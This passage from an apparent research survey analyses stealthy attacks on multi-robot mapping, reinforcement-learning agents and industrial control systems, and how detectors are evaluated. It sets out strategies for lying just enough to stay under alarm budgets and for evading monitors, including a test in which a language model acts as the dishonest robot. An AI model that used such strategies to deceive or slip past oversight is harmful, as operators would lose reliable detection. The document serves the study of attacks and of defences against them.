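A lie of size δ can have three outcomes. If nobody checks it, the full error enters the map. If somebody checks it and no alarm sounds, averaging halves the lie. If an alarm sounds, the map drops the cell and the lie achieves nothing. Writing D(δ) for the chance that a check raises an alarm, the expected damage is

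F(δ) = (1 − q) × (extra error if unchecked) + q(1 − D(δ)) × (extra error after averaging)

The expected number of extra alarms is q(D(δ) − 0.05), since 5% of checks raise an alarm even when nothing is falsified. The attacker chooses how often to use each size of falsification to maximise total damage while keeping the total number of extra alarms below ε. This is again a linear program, and its solution depends on the damage done per extra alarm.

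Suppose the only test is the one on pairs of readings, and the probability of a check is q = 0.1. A false reading can be off by at most 25σ. An unaltered reading is already off by 0.8σ on average, so the largest false reading adds 24.2σ of error if it isn't checked, and the expected damage is 0.9 × 24.2 = 21.8σ. A check would almost certainly raise an alarm, so the false reading causes an average of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 extra alarms. That is about 230σ of damage per extra alarm. A false reading right at the alarm threshold does only 1.8σ of expected damage and causes 0.045 extra alarms, which is about 40σ per extra alarm.

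The same formulas give the following results when checks are rare and when they are almost certain:

| Size of lie | Damage per extra alarm, q = 10% | Damage per extra alarm, q = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 65σ | 2.7σ |
| 2.77σ, the alarm threshold | 40σ | 1.2σ |
| 25σ, the largest possible | 230σ | 1.3σ |

When checks are rare, the attacker does best with a few enormous lies, because a check raises one alarm whether it catches a lie of 8σ or 25σ. When checks are almost certain, small lies work better, because the map drops nearly every large lie but keeps small ones in its averages. The best strategy switches from large lies to small ones when q, the probability of a check, is about 89%.

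At q = 0.1, a robot would have to shift about 700 readings by 0.5σ to cause one extra alarm, but the robots in the experiments could take only 14 readings each. This limits the total damage from such shifts to little more than 1σ. The CUSUM test would also tend to catch small shifts if they continued.

The dishonest robot can do damage in two ways without adding to its risk of detection. It can stay within the CUSUM's drift of an honest reading it has already seen, as described earlier, which moves the average by about 0.8σ. It can also wait until its neighbours have used up their measurements. Every reading identifies the robot that made it, so the dishonest robot can count how many checks the others have left.

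Anand and Pappas suggest setting a deadline for new readings and reserving some checks until after it. To give each of ten readings a 90% chance of being checked, the neighbours would need at least nine reserved checks, and 23 would be enough if they picked at random from those ten. The experiments didn't include this rule.

### Tests with language-model robots

In the experiments, four robots surveyed a 6 × 6 grid. Either a simple script or Qwen3-8B, a small language model, controlled the honest robots. The script checked 35% of the readings from the robot with the fewest neighbours, compared with the formula's guaranteed average of 19%. The language model checked 72%, compared with a guaranteed average of 41%.

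A scripted attacker then followed the strategy from the analysis. The table gives the total error the attacker added and the predicted maximum. Values on the map run from 0 to 100, and each figure in the table is an average over ten episodes.

| Extra alarms allowed | Scripted team | Predicted maximum | Language-model team | Predicted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 36 |
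| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 89 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 150 |

Only one result exceeded its maximum, 59 against 36, because the attacker caused about 0.8 extra alarms instead of the 0.5 it was allowed. The maximum for 0.8 extra alarms is 55, and the difference between 55 and 59 is well within the margin of error. The attacker exceeded its limit because it accounted for only one of the two tests and assumed that each false reading would cause one alarm, although two robots sometimes checked the same reading.

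Anand and Pappas also used the language model as the attacker. Its prompt gave the alarm thresholds, the number of alarms allowed and a running count of the alarms it had caused. Its lies were mostly of the right kind, with at least 90% at 0 or 100, but it told about 12 per episode regardless of the alarm limit. These lies caused 10 to 12 extra alarms, while the scripted attacker did the same damage with about one. A stronger model might well keep better track of its alarms.

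The honest language models checked 68% of the scripted attacker's large lies and 62% of its honest readings, a difference small enough to be chance. They did not use an obvious clue, since with noise of this size an honest robot would record exactly 0 or 100 only about 3% of the time. Checking those readings first should catch many more lies, but an attacker who expected this could report 5 or 95 instead and do almost as much damage. The number of checks also varied unpredictably, from 1 to 13 per robot under the same prompt, so a designer can't rely on the prompt alone to set q.

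### Two attacks that measure their own stealth

Most attacks on neural-network agents have no such calculation, and researchers instead run a detector on the finished attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests an attack called AAT this way. AAT uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to generate each perturbation from recent observations, actions and earlier perturbations. It uses this history over three time spans, the shortest covering five steps. A second component estimates how much more harm a perturbation will do than the average one in the same situation, and steers the transformer towards the most harmful perturbations.

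In Pong, AAT lowered a DQN agent's score from 19.8 to −21.0 with access to the agent's network and to −18.3 without it. Two detectors examined the altered states. EPS-AD measures how far a state lies from natural ones, and LR checks for unusual differences between the layers of a neural network. Across three games, they caught 35% to 47% of AAT's states, compared with 77% to 87% of those from the fast gradient sign method.

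These figures don't show that AAT is hard to detect over an episode. AAT alters the state at every step, so if a detector catches 35% of altered states and its errors are independent, it would miss ten in a row only about 1% of the time. The paper gives no false alarm rate, so the detectors might flag clean states just as often.

AAT uses history, but both detectors evaluate each state separately. PIA, a rival attack, is designed to keep each transition close to a normal one. EPS-AD detected 44% to 49% of PIA's states, about the same as AAT's 43% to 47%, so PIA's more plausible sequences don't seem to have helped it avoid detection.

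*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* presents AdapAM, which attacks a team by altering one member's observation at each step. Its policy first picks the member and then the most harmful action for that member to take. The attacker can't see the agents' networks, so it trains its own networks to imitate their behaviour. It then searches for the smallest change to the observation that makes the member's imitation choose the harmful action.

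In a StarCraft II battle with eight marines on each side, AdapAM reduced the team's win rate from 100% to 0%. To measure stealth, the researchers used a detector that predicts the agents' actions from the current state and flags unlikely ones. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real:

| Task | AdapAM | Random noise on every agent |
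|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 8 agents | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| StarCraft II, 27 agents | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Football, three against one | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Navigation with communication | 0.71 | 0.92 |

AdapAM was harder to detect than random noise in all eight tasks, most clearly in those with large teams. But an F1 score also depends on the share of test cases that are attacks. If half are attacks, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.67, the same as the score in the football task. The paper reports neither a false alarm rate nor a detection delay.

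A detector that adds up evidence over time, such as CUSUM, would be a harder test for AdapAM. AdapAM can switch to a different team member at every step, so a separate CUSUM for each agent might respond slowly. A single CUSUM for the whole team would combine the evidence from all the agents.

### Slow damage to industrial equipment

An attacker who wants to wear out equipment doesn't need to act quickly. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) studied such an attack on industrial control systems like those in water treatment plants. They trained it in simulation, then tested it on physical equipment that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third.

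The attacker delays messages between the controller and the valves without changing their contents. One trained agent, the scheduler, decides when to act and for how long, based partly on the gap between action probabilities that the strategically-timed attack also uses. A second agent, the disturber, chooses which messages to delay. Both earn rewards for disrupting the process and for avoiding detection. The slow version made the system miss its set points by 3%, and an aggressive version by 9%.

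Five neural networks monitored the system. Each examined windows of 256 time steps, so they used history. The table shows the share of attacked windows they detected.

| Attack | What the attacker knows about the detectors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | Nothing | 84–99% |
| Slow | Nothing | 69–70% |
| Slow | General type and some settings | 28–37% |
| Slow | Everything | 0.1% or less |

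The detectors caught 70% of the attacked windows, but only about 51% of their alarms were real. If half of the windows were under attack, the detectors must also have flagged about 68% of the clean ones, so they did hardly better than guessing.

Pasikhani and colleagues also varied how much weight the attacker gave to disruption. At the lowest weight, the equipment moved 4.9% more often than normal and the detectors caught 14% of the attack on average. At the highest weight, the equipment moved 10.8% more often and the detectors caught 16%. The attacker could more than double the extra wear with almost no increase in detection.

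Training the detectors on the attack helped, but much less against an attacker who knew everything about them. They still caught that attacker's slow attack only 5% to 7% of the time. A combination of several detectors and further defences caught it 49% of the time after training against a fixed attacker, and 45% after training against one that kept adapting. The best combination caught it 52% of the time.

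A window of 256 steps is short compared with the life of a valve. Adding up the detectors' scores over many windows might reveal a small, persistent shift that no single window shows. The study left out detectors based on physical rules, but its suggested defences include limits on the time between a command and the equipment's response. Such limits should work well against this attack, because delaying messages lengthens that time.

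### When attacks are rare

Most systems are attacked very rarely, if ever. Suppose an attacker strikes in one episode out of 10,000, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 3% of clean episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it raises one real alarm and about 300 false ones. An operator who investigates each alarm would find a real attack only about once in 300 alarms, and would probably stop investigating long before finding one.

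For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most one clean episode in 10,000. By the delay formula above, making false alarms 300 times rarer requires another ln(300) ≈ 5.7 nats of evidence. At 0.01 nats per step, the attacker could do harm for about 570 more steps before being detected.

Running a second test after each alarm often takes fewer resources. If that test also has a 3% false alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, only about nine false alarms remain for each real one. Two detectors that use the same sensors will often make the same errors, so the second should use a different data source.

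Very low false alarm rates are hard to verify. A detector that raises no alarm in 1,000 episodes without an attack could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 such episodes without an alarm. That many can be run in a simulator, but rarely on a robot.

### What a fair test needs

The studies in this section differ widely in what they test:

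| Study | Detector uses history | False alarm rate controlled | Detection delay measured | Attacker designed against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anand and Pappas | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AAT | No | No | No | No |
| AdapAM | No | No | No | No |
| Pasikhani and colleagues | Yes, 256 steps | No | No | Yes |

The water-treatment study gives the clearest reason to test detectors against adaptive attackers, because its detectors' catch rate fell from about 70% to almost nothing once the attacker knew everything about them. The adaptive attack also has to be strong, since a detector can look good just because the attacker's method was crude, as with the backdoor tests in *PolicyGuard*. One sign of a weak adaptive attack is that the attacker does worse with knowledge of the defence than without it, as happened in the denoising experiments.

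The tester should fix the false alarm rate before running any attack, state whether it applies to each step or each episode, and use the same rate for every attack in the comparison. Otherwise, a change in the threshold can look like a change in stealth.

A test should also measure the time from the first altered step to the alarm. A detector that catches 95% of attacked episodes in 20 steps is more useful than one that catches the same share in 2,000. The results have to include episodes in which the alarm never sounds, because leaving them out makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

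Evaluations should report the harm done before the alarm for several strengths of attack, including weak attacks that last a long time. The adjusted scores for illusory attacks leave this harm out. Evaluations should also count harm that continues after the alarm, because an operator or backup controller needs time to take over, and a drone could crash half a second after the alarm, before either can act.
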